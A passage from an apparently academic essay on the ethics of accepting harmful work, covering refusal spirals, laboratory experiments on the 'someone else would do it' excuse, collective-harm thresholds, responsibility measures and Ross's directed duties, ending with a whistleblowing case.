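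Glover admits that side effects won't always settle the matter. A scientist with little influence, a large family and hardly any chance of other work might still do more good by accepting the job. This description nearly fits George, who has small children and can't easily find work, so the two philosophers disagree less about his case than about how common such cases are.

Glover calls a side effect a spiral when the number of people doing something influences whether others do it, and that influence repeats. People sell a currency because others are selling it, which lowers confidence and leads to more selling. A small party that wins a few more votes than expected seems more worth voting for at the next election. Similarly, a trade that loses some of its respected members may become a little less respectable, making it easier for the next graduate to turn down a job in it.

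Glover says the trouble with spirals is that we can't tell where they start or how fast they will go. A candidate knows how many votes it takes to win an election, but nobody knows how many a small party needs before voters start to take it seriously, and there may be no such number.

### The arithmetic of following

Glover gives no formula, but the simplest kind of spiral is easy to calculate. Let r be the average number of further refusals that each refusal directly prompts. The engineer's refusal prompts r others, those prompt r × r more, and so on. If r is less than 1, the total is

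1 + r + r² + r³ + … = 1/(1 − r).

At r = 0.2, one refusal leads to a total of 1.25 refusals, including the first. The total rises to 5 at r = 0.8 and 10 at r = 0.9. If r is 1 or more, refusals keep spreading until no one is left who might have taken the work.

The multiplier can make her refusal beneficial overall when the refusal itself does harm but the refusals she inspires do good. Suppose licences cap the number of engineers in her trade, so her refusal lets in the next candidate and adds two illnesses a year. Her friends have offers in a related trade with no cap, where each refusal prevents two illnesses a year. The number of friends who follow her, directly or indirectly, is 1/(1 − r) − 1.

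| r | Total refusals | Illnesses a year, compared with accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 more |
| 0.2 | 1.25 | 1.5 more |
| 0.5 | 2 | no change |
| 0.8 | 5 | 6 fewer |
| 0.9 | 10 | 16 fewer |

So a consequentialist tells her to accept if r is below 0.5 and to refuse if it is above, but hardly anyone has measured r for any occupation. A high r doesn't always favour refusing. If her friends' trade also had a cap, and their replacements were as careless as hers, each refusal would add two illnesses. At r = 0.8, her refusal would then lead to ten more people falling ill every year.

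Only real refusals count, so a friend who admires her decision but would never have applied adds nothing to the total. r is also unlikely to stay constant. The first few people to turn down a respectable job may look eccentric and persuade nobody, while the fiftieth may persuade several. Later r must fall, as the trade runs out of people who are open to persuasion.

A deontologist who thinks the job is wrong doesn't need this number. If the engineer has a duty to the villagers not to poison them, she has it whether or not anyone follows her example. A consequentialist who excludes effects that come about through other people's voluntary acts would also leave out r, since the engineer's friends make their own decisions.

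### How a choice spreads

The engineer has seen the plant and its drain but her classmates haven't, so her choice is a signal, an act from which other people infer something they can't observe. Accepting should generally encourage applicants, and refusing should discourage them. But refusing discourages them only if they know that she had an offer and why she declined it. Otherwise they will probably assume that she took a better-paid job. One could test this by comparing how many classmates apply after hearing her reasons with how many apply after hearing only that she went elsewhere.

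However, the classmates most likely to listen to her are the scrupulous ones. In Schneider and colleagues' laboratory labour markets, more honest workers were also more willing to pay for a better outcome. If her refusal drives away careful engineers and leaves the careless ones, the plants will have fewer and worse applicants.

Her choice also affects her reputation, and so whether people believe her later. Glover expects a weapons scientist who criticises weapons research to look like a hypocrite. That seems right for someone who stays in the job. But someone who joins, sees what goes on and resigns may well be more convincing than a critic who never worked there, so it is hard to predict whether taking the job would make her more or less credible. A simple test would be to show people the same criticism of the plant, attributed to an employee, a former employee or an outsider, and ask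 how far they believe it.

An employer can also benefit from a worker's reputation. If a well-known toxicologist joins the plant, regulators and villagers may conclude that the run-off is under control. She gives the company legitimacy, which she can withhold by refusing the job. How much she adds depends on how much more standing she has than the next candidate, and a new graduate would add almost none. If the company puts her in its brochures or sends her to public meetings, that is a sign that her reputation matters. A deontologist may object even if her name reassures few people or none, because nobody should let a company use her name to reassure people it is making ill.

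The effect on the worker's character is the one effect that Williams's argument about guilt does not rule out. Glover imagines a scientist who takes the weapons job intending to work as slowly as he can without being fired. He would have to deceive his colleagues every day, and Glover doubts that he could keep the habit out of the rest of his life. He may also come to feel disgust at himself, much as an atheist who went to church as a child may feel guilty about staying in bed on Sunday. A little self-disgust does no great harm, but Glover thinks people generally need some self-respect to behave well, so a lot of it could defeat the purpose of taking the job.

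The engineer may be in more danger of getting used to the plant's practices. Her case for accepting the job depends on her doing less harm than the next candidate would. If she does just as much harm after five years of budget meetings, that case no longer holds. Daily contact with the problem could instead make her more careful. To check whether she is changing, she could list what she would refuse to do before starting the job, give the list to a friend, and review it with the friend every year. The plant's own measurements of the run-off would be better evidence.

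### The replacement excuse in the laboratory

Economists have studied the narrower question of whether people behave worse when they expect someone else to do the harm anyway. Falk, Neuber and Szech (2019), in *Diffusion of Being Pivotal and Immoral Outcomes*, showed 252 people, most of them students, a video of mice dying in gas, then gave them a choice between receiving €10 and saving a mouse's life. The mice in the experiment were healthy but of no use for research, and laboratories normally gas such animals, so the experiment saved every mouse that a participant spared. Participants learned this only afterwards.

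In one experiment, 124 people each decided alone whether to take money and have a mouse killed. Another 128 decided in groups of eight. All members of a group chose at the same time, and if even one took the money, all eight of the group's mice died. A significantly larger share of people took the money in groups than alone, and every group lost all its mice. Group members who thought their own choice was more likely to decide the outcome were less willing to kill.

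A consequentialist could defend people who took the money in a group. In an earlier experiment with the same stakes, 46% of people who decided alone took it. If each member of a group of eight took the money at that rate, the chance that the other seven would all refuse, which is the only case where one person's refusal matters, is 0.54 to the seventh power, or about 1.3%. A refusal would then save about a tenth of a mouse on average, at the same cost of €10. Being in a group therefore gives someone who cares about results much less reason to refuse, but it doesn't weaken the reason for someone who thinks it wrong to kill a mouse for money. Falk and colleagues accordingly link the excuse to consequentialist thinking.

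They repeated the experiment with a choice between €10 for oneself and €15 for a charity that helps children with cancer. Again people were more selfish in groups. In a second round, those who decided alone donated about as often as before, while those in groups donated less often. In another version the group members chose in turn, and once they knew that someone had taken the money, almost nobody chose the donation. This looks like one of Glover's downward spirals, although here the first selfish choice had already settled the outcome, so anyone who chose the donation afterwards gave up the money without helping the charity.

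A person can believe that someone else would have done the same work and still reject that as an excuse. Falk and colleagues quote Andrew Fastow, the finance chief of the energy company Enron, who served six years in prison for helping to conceal its losses. Fastow said that if he had objected, "they would have just found another CFO, but that doesn't excuse it".

Social norms may explain why some people resist the excuse that someone else would do the work anyway. In *The limits to moral erosion in markets*, Bartling and Özdemir (2023) ran a series of experiments in which a competitor might step in if a participant gave up a profitable but selfish act. They conclude that their data are consistent with the possibility that a clear moral norm limits the excuse. The 2017 working paper made the stronger claim that people didn't use the excuse where a norm condemned the act, and were more inclined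 to act selfishly under threat of replacement where no norm existed. If something like this is true, a refusal that helps establish a norm could do more good than just depriving an employer of one worker.

### Do markets make it worse?

In 2013, Armin Falk and Nora Szech published an experiment that seemed to show that markets erode moral values. Among people who decided alone, 46% accepted €10 for a mouse's death. Others bargained in pairs over how to split €20, knowing that a deal would kill a mouse, and 72% of the sellers were willing to settle for €10 or less.

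Bartling, Fehr and Özdemir (2020), in *Does Market Interaction Erode Moral Values?*, noticed that the people who decided alone had chosen once, while the traders had bargained for ten rounds, so repetition rather than the market might explain the difference. To test this, they recruited 604 people in Zurich and varied repetition and market interaction separately. Participants could share up to 20 Swiss francs, but if they did, the researchers would not donate 60 francs for an operation on a leprosy patient in India. In a separate group of 62, all but one expected most people to disapprove of taking the money.

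With a single round, 41.2% of those who decided alone and 41.8% of those who bargained would cancel the operation for 10 francs or less. With ten rounds, the figures were 69.4% and 74.5%, and the gap between the two groups could easily be due to chance. Bartling and colleagues conclude that repetition, rather than the market, lowered people's standards.

Part of the increase comes from the counting method, which Bartling and colleagues took from Falk and Szech. It counted anyone who would accept 10 francs or less in even one of ten rounds as willing. Based on each person's median round, the share is about 57% in both conditions, which is still higher than 41%. People also didn't get steadily worse. Among those who decided alone, about 40% named the same price in every round, and the rest moved up and down. Bartling and colleagues suggest that some people treat a good choice as a licence for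 a bad one later. If that carries over to work, the engineer should worry about occasional lapses at least as much as about a slow decline.

In *Morals in Multi-Unit Markets* (2024), Ziegler, Romagnoli and Offerman pointed out that these markets hardly let one trader replace another, because when each person can trade only once, anyone who abstains reduces the amount of trade. They set up markets of five buyers and five sellers in which every trade cancelled a €1.50 donation to UNICEF for measles vaccine. The first trade was worth €3.80 to the two parties together, and the last ones only €0.20. They ran three versions, each with 100 participants. In one, each person could trade once, and in another, three times. In the third, anyone could make all 15 trades, so nobody could prevent a trade by abstaining.

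When people could trade once, they made 75.5% of the trades that completely selfish people would have made, and when they could trade three times, they made 78.3%. When anyone could replace anyone else, they made 99%. In that version, 83% of participants tried to make the least profitable trades, compared with 16% when people could trade once and 32% when they could trade three times. Groups made up only of people with middling scruples still made 99.8% of the trades, so the damage didn't depend on a few ruthless traders.

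Ziegler and colleagues also found some effect of the market itself, even with equal repetition. Over four rounds, 59% of people who decided alone cancelled at least one donation for its value or less, compared with 89% in the market where each person could trade once. So repetition probably doesn't explain all of the difference between markets and individual decisions.

Their results also cast doubt on how well norms protect against such behavior. Participants in all three markets rated cancelling a donation for €1 as roughly "somewhat socially inappropriate", yet most of them did it once they were replaceable. Preventing it may take a stronger norm, or one that other people can enforce.

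### The nearest thing to a measured r

In a follow-up with 200 people, Ziegler and colleagues changed what traders believed about each other. Before one late trade, some saw figures from an earlier market where many people had stayed active, and others saw figures from one where nobody had. The second group expected 3.7 fewer of their nine fellow traders to be active. Among traders whose turn came first, 44% of the second group tried to trade, compared with 70% of the first group. Each additional person a trader expected to be active raised the trader's own chance of trading by about 5.5 percentage points.

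This permits a rough estimate of r. If one of ten traders visibly stops, and each of the other nine then expects one fewer person to be active, each one's chance of trading falls by 5.5 percentage points. Across the nine, that is about half a trader fewer on average. On these assumptions r is about 0.5, and one withdrawal leads to two, counting the first, which is the break-even point in the engineer's table. It would be rash to apply this figure to pesticides, because these traders sat in one room with identical incentives and had just read how many others were active, whereas most engineers never hear who turned down a job.

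The mechanism may still carry over to job choices. Each trader's excuse was that the others would trade anyway, and the others traded partly because they had the same excuse. When one person refuses, that excuse becomes slightly less true for everyone else.

### When a sentence is enough

People can use the excuse without a market or any new facts. *Excuse My Behavior* (Danzer and Holzmann, 2025) reports a preregistered survey experiment in which 2,369 Germans chose between a cheap product with high carbon emissions and a more expensive one with lower emissions. They could fly from Munich to Paris or take the train, buy an ordinary or an organic cotton shirt, and buy apples from New Zealand or from Germany. For a random fifth of participants, the researchers carried out one of the choices. Someone who had picked the flight received the €25 saving, and someone who had picked the train triggered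 a donation to offset 156 kg of carbon dioxide.

Some participants also read that if they didn't take the flight or buy the product, someone else might. In the preliminary results, reading this raised the share choosing the flight by 5.5 percentage points and the share choosing the ordinary shirt by 5.4, though the evidence for the shirt is weak. It had no clear effect on which apples people chose. Across the whole sample, 35% chose the flight, so the effect on flights is modest but not trivial for one sentence.

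The excuse that the seat might stay empty, or that the product might be thrown away, had a larger effect. Participants who read it chose the flight 12.1 points more often, the shirt 11.5 and the apples 7.9. The two excuses contradict each other, since one assumes that somebody else will take the seat or product and the other that nobody will. Yet both led people to think that selfish choices were more common, at least for flights and shirts. Danzer and Holzmann had expected the excuse about waste to have the opposite effect, and suspect that people adjusted their beliefs to suit themselves.

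Recruiters can tell an engineer that ten others want the job, or that a well-funded post will stay empty without her. If the work is harmful, the second claim is a reason to refuse, because an empty post is the best result her refusal can have.

### From ten euros to a career

Choosing a career is very different from making the choices in these experiments. The participants gave up about the price of a lunch, decided within a few minutes, and mostly never learned who the others were. An engineer who turns down a job may give up years of salary, and her family and friends will know. Because the participants were anonymous, the experiments also leave out almost all the effects of signalling, reputation and legitimacy. They therefore show fairly well how people behave when they expect someone to replace them, but very little about how one person's refusal influences others.

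Experiments suggest that some people keep their scruples even when abstaining can achieve nothing. In Ziegler and colleagues' open market, 28% of the more scrupulous half of traders never tried to make the least profitable trades. Schneider and colleagues saw the same reluctance in their gun experiment.

The excuse "if I don't do it, someone else will" is also more accurate in the laboratory, where researchers can write a rule that makes every participant replaceable. In most real trades, one person's refusal reduces the number of filled jobs by a fraction of a job, so the excuse is usually an overstatement. People who accept it when it is true and they stand to gain €10 may well accept it when it is only partly true and they stand to gain a salary, which also gives them more reason not to check whether it is true.

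Measuring r for real careers wouldn't be very difficult. A university could tell a random half of its final-year engineering students about recent graduates who had turned down certain employers, and why, then count the applications those employers received from each half. It would need enough such graduates who were willing to discuss their decisions and have them shared.

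## Small contributions to large harms

So far the engineer has worked at one plant that makes a countable number of people ill, but much harmful work involves many more contributors. Thousands of employees design, make and sell a dangerous product, or hundreds of plants release waste into the same river, and each worker can say that the harm would be just as great without her. Sometimes a contribution only seems negligible next to the whole problem, as when a doctor thinks saving one patient hardly counts because world poverty is so vast. But some contributions really are tiny, and philosophers disagree about whether they count for a little or for nothing.

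### Two thresholds and a bowl of beans

Glover distinguishes two kinds of threshold. An absolute threshold is a sharp line between two outcomes. If one candidate has 1,000 votes, her rival loses with 999 and wins with 1,001. A vote that leaves the rival short of that line doesn't affect who wins, and Glover accepts that a consequentialist then has no reason to cast it, apart from any side effects.

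Someone who runs an electric heater during a power shortage may leave a whole community without electricity for a hundredth of a second longer. This loss is below the discrimination threshold, the smallest difference that people can notice, but it is real and grows with every extra heater.

Glover thinks it is a mistake to treat the second kind of case like the first. He imagines 100 armed bandits who come upon 100 unarmed villagers at lunch. Each bandit takes one villager's meal. The bandits return a week later with moral qualms, but then they notice that every bowl holds 100 beans and that nobody can taste the difference one bean makes. So each bandit takes one bean from each of the 100 bowls. The villagers again go without lunch, though no bandit has taken a noticeable amount from any of them. Anyone who counts an unnoticeable loss as zero has to agree that the second raid was harmless.

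To avoid concluding that acts with imperceptible effects do no harm, Glover proposes the Principle of Divisibility. Where harm is a matter of degree, an act whose effect is too small to notice counts as a fraction of a noticeable harm. If 100 such acts together make a noticeable difference, each causes a hundredth of it. A bandit who takes one bean from each of 100 lunches, each containing 100 beans, therefore does as much harm as he did the week before, when he stole one whole lunch.

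The principle doesn't cover absolute thresholds, and Glover is inclined not to apply it when the acts never add up to anything noticeable. If only one household ignores the appeal to save electricity, he counts its heater as harmless. *Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann, 2014) finds the argument for the principle weak, because Glover only points to the unpleasant results of rejecting it. The bean example may make the principle look more secure than it is. A lunch is the sum of its beans, but it is much less clear that a pain is the sum of many pains that nobody feels.

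It also matters whether employees count a day's work or many years of it as one contribution. Spiekermann cites John Broome's estimate that the lifetime carbon emissions of a typical person in a rich country destroy more than six months of healthy human life, although a short Sunday drive may have no noticeable effect. Likewise, an employee whose work does no visible harm on any given day still has to consider what twenty years of it will do.

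### Why equal shares mislead

In the third chapter of *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit argued against the share-of-the-total view, which goes further than Glover by dividing every joint result equally. On this view, if 1,000 employees together cause 1,000 illnesses, each is responsible for one.

Kagan (2011), in *Do I Make a Difference?*, gives a short version of Parfit's objection to the share-of-the-total view. Five people together save 25 lives, although any four of them could have done it. On this view, each has saved five. Suppose one of the five could have gone elsewhere and saved one other person. The view implies that she should stay, because her share of the group's rescue is larger than one life. But 26 people would live if she left, and only 25 if she stayed.

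A person's share can also understate the difference they make. If only four rescuers are available and all four are needed to save 25 people, each has a share of 6.25 lives. A rescuer who relied on that figure might leave to save ten people elsewhere, and the 25 would die. A doctor choosing between an overstaffed charity and a short-handed one could make either mistake, because dividing a group's total by its size does not show what would happen if she joined.

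### Kagan's triggers

Kagan thinks consequentialists can manage without shares. His main example is a shopper buying a factory-farmed chicken. The butcher doesn't react to each sale, but orders another crate of 25 whenever 25 have gone. Most purchases therefore change nothing, and a few lead to the suffering of 25 more birds. A shopper who doesn't know how many have gone has a 1 in 25 chance of making a difference to 25 chickens, so the expected harm is

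1/25 × 25 = 1 chicken.

If the order changes after every T purchases, each purchase has a 1 in T chance of triggering a harm of T chickens, so the expected harm is one chicken whatever the value of T. Likewise, a 1 in 1,000 chance of triggering 1,000 units of harm is an expected harm of one unit.

When the day's total is an exact multiple of 25, every buyer makes a difference, not just the 25th. If 150 people each buy a chicken that day, the butcher orders six crates, but he would have ordered five if any one of them had stayed away. If 67 people buy one, none of them makes a difference, because 66 sales would also have led to two crates. Each buyer's chance of making a difference is still 1 in 25, but it is the chance that the total is a multiple of 25.

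Kagan applies the same reasoning to pollution. He describes thousands of factories with chimneys so tall that nobody breathes in more than one molecule from each factory. If a person falls ill when the number of molecules in her body passes some limit, each factory has a small chance of supplying the molecule that makes her ill. That chance adds up across everyone downwind.

Kagan's result is often the same as an equal share, but he calculates it from what might happen if one person acted differently, so it changes with what that person knows. Suppose the shopper learns from a reliable caller that exactly 66 other people will buy a chicken today. Then her purchase does no harm, and Kagan accepts that a consequentialist has no objection to it unless it encourages other people to buy chicken.

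### Slack

Budolfson (2018) argues in *The inefficacy objection to consequentialism* that people usually know something of this kind, even without a caller. His example is Richard, who prints paper T-shirts in his basement. Richard prints 20,000 a month, always sells between 14,000 and 16,000 to customers, and sells the leftovers to a neighbour who burns them in a stove. He would print 25,000 the next month only if he sold more than 18,000 to customers. On Kagan's reasoning, buying a shirt should cause about one extra shirt to be printed on average. But the expected effect is almost zero, because customer sales never come near 18,000.

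Suppose Richard's sales follow a bell curve with a mean of 15,000 and a standard deviation of 500. The chance that exactly 18,000 other people buy a shirt is about 1 in 80 billion. Multiplying that by 5,000 shirts gives an expected effect of about one sixteen-millionth of a shirt.

Budolfson thinks real supply chains have enough slack to work in much the same way. Shops sell old meat for dog food. Many ranchers raise as many cattle as their land and money allow, and feed them less when times are bad. Employers have slack too. When one person leaves a large company, her colleagues work late or a manager postpones something, and the product comes out on the same day it would have if she had stayed.

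Hedden, in *Consequentialism and Collective Action*, replies that slack moves the triggers further apart without removing them, and that a rarer trigger generally has a bigger effect. Lower profits may not change this year's herd, but they can discourage investment and leave ranchers with less money the year after. Hedden adds that the T-shirt buyer knows both where the trigger is and how many shirts Richard usually sells, whereas hardly anyone knows either fact about the world's chicken trade. The expected harm also needn't be as large as the average. If one chicken's suffering outweighs the pleasure of 100 chicken dinners, buying a chicken is wrong even if each purchase is expected to add only a hundredth of a bird.

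These replies seem strong for chickens but weaker for a single employer. Hedden concedes that the calculation would fail if someone had arranged for demand to stay away from the trigger, but sees little reason to expect this in a worldwide trade with many independent producers. A personnel department does arrange this, since it knows roughly how many people resign each year and keeps enough staff that ordinary resignations don't stop the work. An employee can also often see how much slack there is. Her leaving may well delay the product if her team has been two people short since spring, but almost certainly won't if the team has people with nothing to do.

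A blog post, *When is inefficacy objectionable* (2020), questions whether slack is a problem for consequentialists even where it is real. If the slack is so large that no likely number of refusals would use it up, the group has no more reason to refuse than the individual has. That seems right where refusing is hopeless, but some cases are less extreme. Suppose a company would drop a product if 100 of its engineers resigned, and 30 resign in a normal year. One more resignation would be almost useless, but 70 more would get the product dropped. A consequentialist would advise an engineer there to organise the other 69, perhaps while staying at the company.

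### Harms without a trigger

Kagan's argument requires a point at which one more contribution triggers harm, and some harms don't seem to have one. In a case he adapts from Parfit, 1,000 people each control a switch on a torture machine. The victim feels nothing when all the switches are off and is in agony when they are all on. Each switch raises the current so slightly that he can't tell whether 777 or 778 are on. No one who flips a switch seems to make his pain any worse.

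Kagan answers that such a case is impossible. At zero switches, the victim says he is not in pain. If each added switch felt no different to him, he would have to give the same answer all the way up to 1,000. But at 1,000 he says he is in pain. His answer must therefore change at some point, even if only from reporting mild discomfort ten times in a hundred to reporting it eleven times, and Kagan concludes that at least one switch changes how he feels. Nobody knows which one, so every switch carries some expected harm.

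The philosopher Julia Nefsky objected in 2011 that this inference is hasty. Spiekermann agrees, explaining that a victim can correctly report both that a step feels just like the last one and that he is now in pain, although he denied being in pain one step earlier. A change in his report therefore doesn't prove that adjacent steps feel different. The argument resembles the sorites paradox, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Sorites Paradox* (1997) traces to an ancient puzzle about how heaps can exist when no single grain of wheat seems to turn a few grains into a heap.

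Hedden defends Kagan's conclusion with a different argument. If one state is exactly as painful as a second, and the second exactly as painful as a third, then the first is exactly as painful as the third. A chain of exactly equal pains can't lead from no pain to agony, so at least one switch makes the pain worse, whether or not the victim can tell. He compares this to temperature, since two objects may differ in temperature even if a thermometer gives the same reading for both.

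This is a good reason to think that a trigger exists, but the trigger may not matter morally. Gunnemyr (2024), in *Making a vague difference*, argues that the best theories of vagueness imply a threshold in every such case, though not necessarily a perceptible one. People who think only perceptible differences matter can therefore accept that the threshold exists and still deny that crossing it does any harm.

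Spiekermann drops the assumption that an act must make a difference by itself, with everyone else's acts held fixed. He asks whether the act could combine with others that people might or might not perform, forming a group just large enough for the victim to notice. If it could, the act contributes to an expected harm. If 999 people have already flipped their switches irrevocably, the last person's flip adds nothing the victim can feel, and Spiekermann's intuition is that this flip isn't wrong.

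Work that does good raises the same problem. Parfit imagines 10,000 people who each have a pint of water, and 10,000 men suffering from thirst in a desert. Anyone who pours her pint into the shared water cart gives each man about one extra drop, which he won't notice. In *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, Nefsky (2023) argues that moral reasons to take part, such as expressing solidarity, can't solve the problem by themselves, because a supporter could express solidarity just as well by holding up a banner and keeping her water. Nefsky thinks we need to explain how the pint itself helps. On her view, it can make progress towards relieving the thirst without making the difference between one outcome and another.

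Few jobs produce a harm that increases as gradually as the torture machine's. Illness and death usually have triggers in the body, even if nobody can find them. The difficulty is more serious for workers who add a little to the haze over a city or the noise around an airport, because the harm lies in how things look or sound.

### Two engineers, one discharge

Suppose two engineers at a plant each have the authority to empty a tank of waste into the river. Both independently approve it, and 20 villagers fall ill. Either approval would have been enough. How much of the harm is each engineer responsible for?

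An engineer's marginal difference is what would have changed if that engineer had acted otherwise and everyone else had acted as they did. If the first engineer had refused, the second would still have released the waste, and vice versa. So neither made a marginal difference, although together they made 20 people ill.

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953, divides a total among the people who produced it. If the engineers approve one after the other, the first causes all 20 illnesses and the second causes none. Both orders are equally likely, so each engineer's average is 10 illnesses, or half the harm.

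The computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed another measure in 2004, called degree of responsibility. It equals 1/(k + 1), where k is the smallest number of other changes that would make a person's act pivotal, meaning that the outcome would have been different without it. The first engineer's act would be pivotal if the second refused. That is one change, so k is 1 and her degree of responsibility is 1/2.

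The last two measures agree here only by coincidence. The table gives each person's figure as a proportion of the whole harm, except in the last column, which shows how close each person is to being pivotal.

| Who approves | Marginal difference | Shapley value | Degree of responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two people, either enough | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| Two people, both necessary | 1 | 1/2 | 1 |
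| Eleven people, any six enough | 0 | 1/11 | 1/6 |

Only the Shapley values always add up to the total harm. When both approvals are necessary, each engineer's marginal difference is all 20 illnesses, so the two differences add up to 40. Each difference is still correct, since either engineer could have prevented all 20.

A consequentialist deciding what to do needs to know what difference an act would make, and the zeros in the table give that difference only if the others' choices are already settled. If an engineer thinks there is a 90% chance that her colleague will approve, there is a 10% chance that her own approval would make the difference to 20 illnesses, so approving adds two expected illnesses. She also has to compare approving with her other options, such as warning the colleague or telling the regulator. If she is certain that he will approve whatever she does, her approval adds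 no illnesses. Parfit discussed two assassins in this position, whose bullets hit the same heart at the same moment, and thought that each may act wrongly because their acts together kill. According to Spiekermann, Frank Jackson replied that consequentialists should stick to their view and deny that either act is wrong on its own.

Parfit's answer needs a way to determine which acts belong to the group. In *Fairness, Participation and the Real Problem of Collective Harm*, Nefsky asks why a person whose act makes no difference should count as part of the group that does the harm. A deontologist may think the question less urgent for assassins than for shoppers. As Budolfson points out, someone who joins a group assault violates the victim's rights even if the outcome would have been the same without him.

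The Shapley value is useful for dividing costs afterwards, for instance if the engineers have to compensate the villagers. As a guide to choosing work, it has the same fault as equal shares. Each of the five rescuers has a Shapley value of five lives, including the one who could leave without any of the 25 dying.

Chockler and Halpern measure how close a person came to being pivotal in what actually happened, which helps explain why one voter in an 11–0 decision seems less responsible than one in a 6–5 decision. They define blame as the degree of responsibility a person should have expected, given her beliefs. Neither measure accounts for how bad the harm was or what else she could have done. Someone who used such measures to decide what to do could also lower her score without helping the villagers. If the company has a third engineer approve the discharge, the same 20 people fall ill, but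 each engineer's Shapley value and degree of responsibility fall from 1/2 to 1/3.

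## Duties owed to particular people

In the sums so far, an illness counts once, whether the victim is a stranger, a colleague or someone the engineer has promised to protect. W. D. Ross (1930) thought this was the essential defect of utilitarianism. In *The Right and the Good*, he complained that utilitarians miss the "highly personal character of duty". On their theory, he argued, my neighbours matter to me only as people I might benefit. But a neighbour may also be my creditor, my child, my friend or someone I have made a promise to, and each of these relations gives me a duty to that person that I don't have to others.

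### A promise and 1,001 units of good

Ross called these prima facie duties, meaning that fulfilling one would be the right thing to do if nothing else of moral importance were at stake. He listed seven kinds: keeping promises, making up for one's wrongs, returning favours, matching happiness to merit, doing good, improving oneself and not injuring others. He thought the duty not to injure more binding than the duty to do good, so in general we may not steal from one person to give alms to another.

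Several of these duties usually apply at once, and Ross offered no formula for ranking them. A person has to study her situation until she forms an opinion about which duty is most pressing, and she may be wrong. Ross replied to critics that anyone who counts both knowledge and pleasure as good has the same problem, since no formula sets how much pleasure a given amount of knowledge is worth. His reply is fair, but it has less force against someone who counts only illnesses.

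In one of Ross's examples, keeping a promise would produce 1,000 units of good for the person it was made to, while breaking it would produce 1,001 for somebody else. If everything else is equal, a utilitarian has to break the promise for one extra unit. Ross thought only a much larger gain could justify that.

Utilitarians answer with a second-order effect. Each broken promise weakens people's confidence in promises, and the whole system of commercial credit rests on that confidence. Suppose this effect adds 30 units to the value of keeping the promise and takes 20 from the value of breaking it. The totals change from 1,000 and 1,001 to 1,030 and 981, which favors keeping it. But Ross pointed out that this only raises the benefit needed to justify breaking the promise. If breaking it would give the other person 1,051 units, the totals are 1,030 and 1,031, and the utilitarian again has to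 break it for one unit. Ross also suspected utilitarians of exaggerating how much a single broken promise damages public confidence. He imagined two men dying together, alone, one of whom has promised the other something. Breaking the promise would not affect anyone's confidence, yet it would be odd to conclude that the promise no longer binds him.

Ross thought that people with no special obligations ought to do the most good, and that even special obligations could be outweighed. He would miss a trivial appointment with a friend to help the victims of an accident, but he would still feel compunction and would have a duty to make it up to the friend somehow. A consequentialist who has done the best thing available has no reason to make amends unless doing so would itself do some good.

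### Doing wrong and wronging someone

Philosophers now call a duty to a particular person a directed duty, and say that whoever breaks it wrongs that person. Thompson, in *What is it to Wrong Someone?*, introduces the idea with a woman called Sylvia. It would be wrong to kill her to move up one place on the waiting list for law school, to get organs that could save five patients, or to stop a tyrant from murdering several other people. Your aims get nobler from case to case, but in each one you owe it to Sylvia not to kill her.

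People can also do wrong without wronging anyone. If someone pries into my affairs and I lie to him, I may have reason to be ashamed, but Thompson doubts that I have wronged him. Thompson also describes A. I. Melden and T. M. Scanlon's criticism of John Rawls, who explained promises as a fair practice that benefits everyone. They objected that, on this explanation, everyone in the practice has the same complaint about a broken promise, and the person who received the promise has no special one. The utilitarian argument about public confidence seems to have the same flaw.

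De Kenessey (2019) thinks most everyday duties are directed. For example, you owe it to your colleagues to go to a department meeting, to your partner to do the dishes, and to a friend to turn up to pub trivia as promised. R. Jay Wallace goes further and treats all of interpersonal morality as directed. In an interview for the Blog of the APA's *Recently Published Book Spotlight* (2019), he explains that every directed duty comes with a claim held by the person to whom it is owed. You owe it to strangers on the pavement not to block their way, even though you have never met them or promised them anything. So the engineer can owe something to villagers whose names she will never learn.

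Kumar (2020), reviewing Wallace's book *The Moral Nexus*, explains what such a claim involves. The person under the duty should treat it as a presumptive limit on her plans. The person with the claim may resent a breach and is in a privileged position to forgive it. The claim also concerns the conduct of the person under the duty, so she can't break a promise in order to spend the time urging other people to keep theirs.

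This helps to explain constraints, which can otherwise look irrational because they forbid poisoning people even when doing a little of it would prevent more. Wallace would answer that the villagers hold one claim against the engineer and another against the next candidate. If the engineer took the job, she would stop the next candidate from violating the claim against him, but she would violate the claim against her.

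### Whom a worker owes

Besides the duties we have to everyone, Ross recognised special obligations, which arise when we injure someone, accept a benefit or make a promise. A promise can be implicit, as when we deliberately lead someone to count on us. Role obligations come with a position. Michael Hardimon argued in 1994 that a role's function determines its obligations, and that these obligations bind people who could accept the role on reflection.

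A doctor owes her patients treatment and confidentiality that she doesn't owe to passers-by, and a lawyer has similar duties to her clients. Workers also have duties to colleagues who rely on them. If the engineer tells a maintenance crew that a tank is empty, they climb in because they trust her. She owes her employer the work it pays for and discretion about what she learns there. She also owes her children support, which may be a reason to take a job that she would refuse if she lived alone.

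The people an engineer's work may harm have a claim that she not injure them, and if she already has, she also owes them what Ross calls a duty of reparation. Someone applying for the job can respect the villagers' claims by not taking it. An engineer who has worked there for five years may also owe them help with cleaning the river or getting compensation, and resigning would not end that duty.

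### Blowing the whistle

Suppose the engineer has taken the job and discovers that her manager sends the regulator false figures about the run-off. Her contract forbids her to disclose company data. If the plant closes, her colleagues will lose their jobs and her children will lose her income. But the villagers can't protect themselves from a danger they don't know about, and roughly one of them falls ill every five weeks.

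Her promise of confidentiality is weaker here than it looks. Applbaum (2000) says in *Ethics for Adversaries*, a book about professionals who harm others in their work, that "a promise to wrong another has no moral force". If that is right, her contract can't oblige her to hide the figures, though it can still oblige her to keep the pesticide recipe secret. So she should disclose only what the villagers need.

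The other duties affect how she does it. Loyalty is a reason to speak to the manager first, provided he won't use the time to destroy the records. She could warn colleagues who had no part in the deception, and look for another job so that her children don't suffer. None of these duties seems weighty enough to justify keeping quiet for a year while ten people fall ill. If Ross is right, though, she should still feel some compunction towards the colleagues who lose their jobs.

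Other cases are harder because the secret belongs to someone who trusted the worker with it. Doctors, for instance, keep confidences when disclosing them would prevent harm, one of the practices Applbaum questions. A patient may have spoken only because she was talking to a doctor, whereas the manager never confided in the engineer.

Applbaum also thinks public officials should decide whether they may act against a superior by judging both how serious the injustice is and whether the superior has legitimate authority over the matter. This test works fairly well for private employees too. The manager has authority to set the production schedule but not to deceive the regulator.

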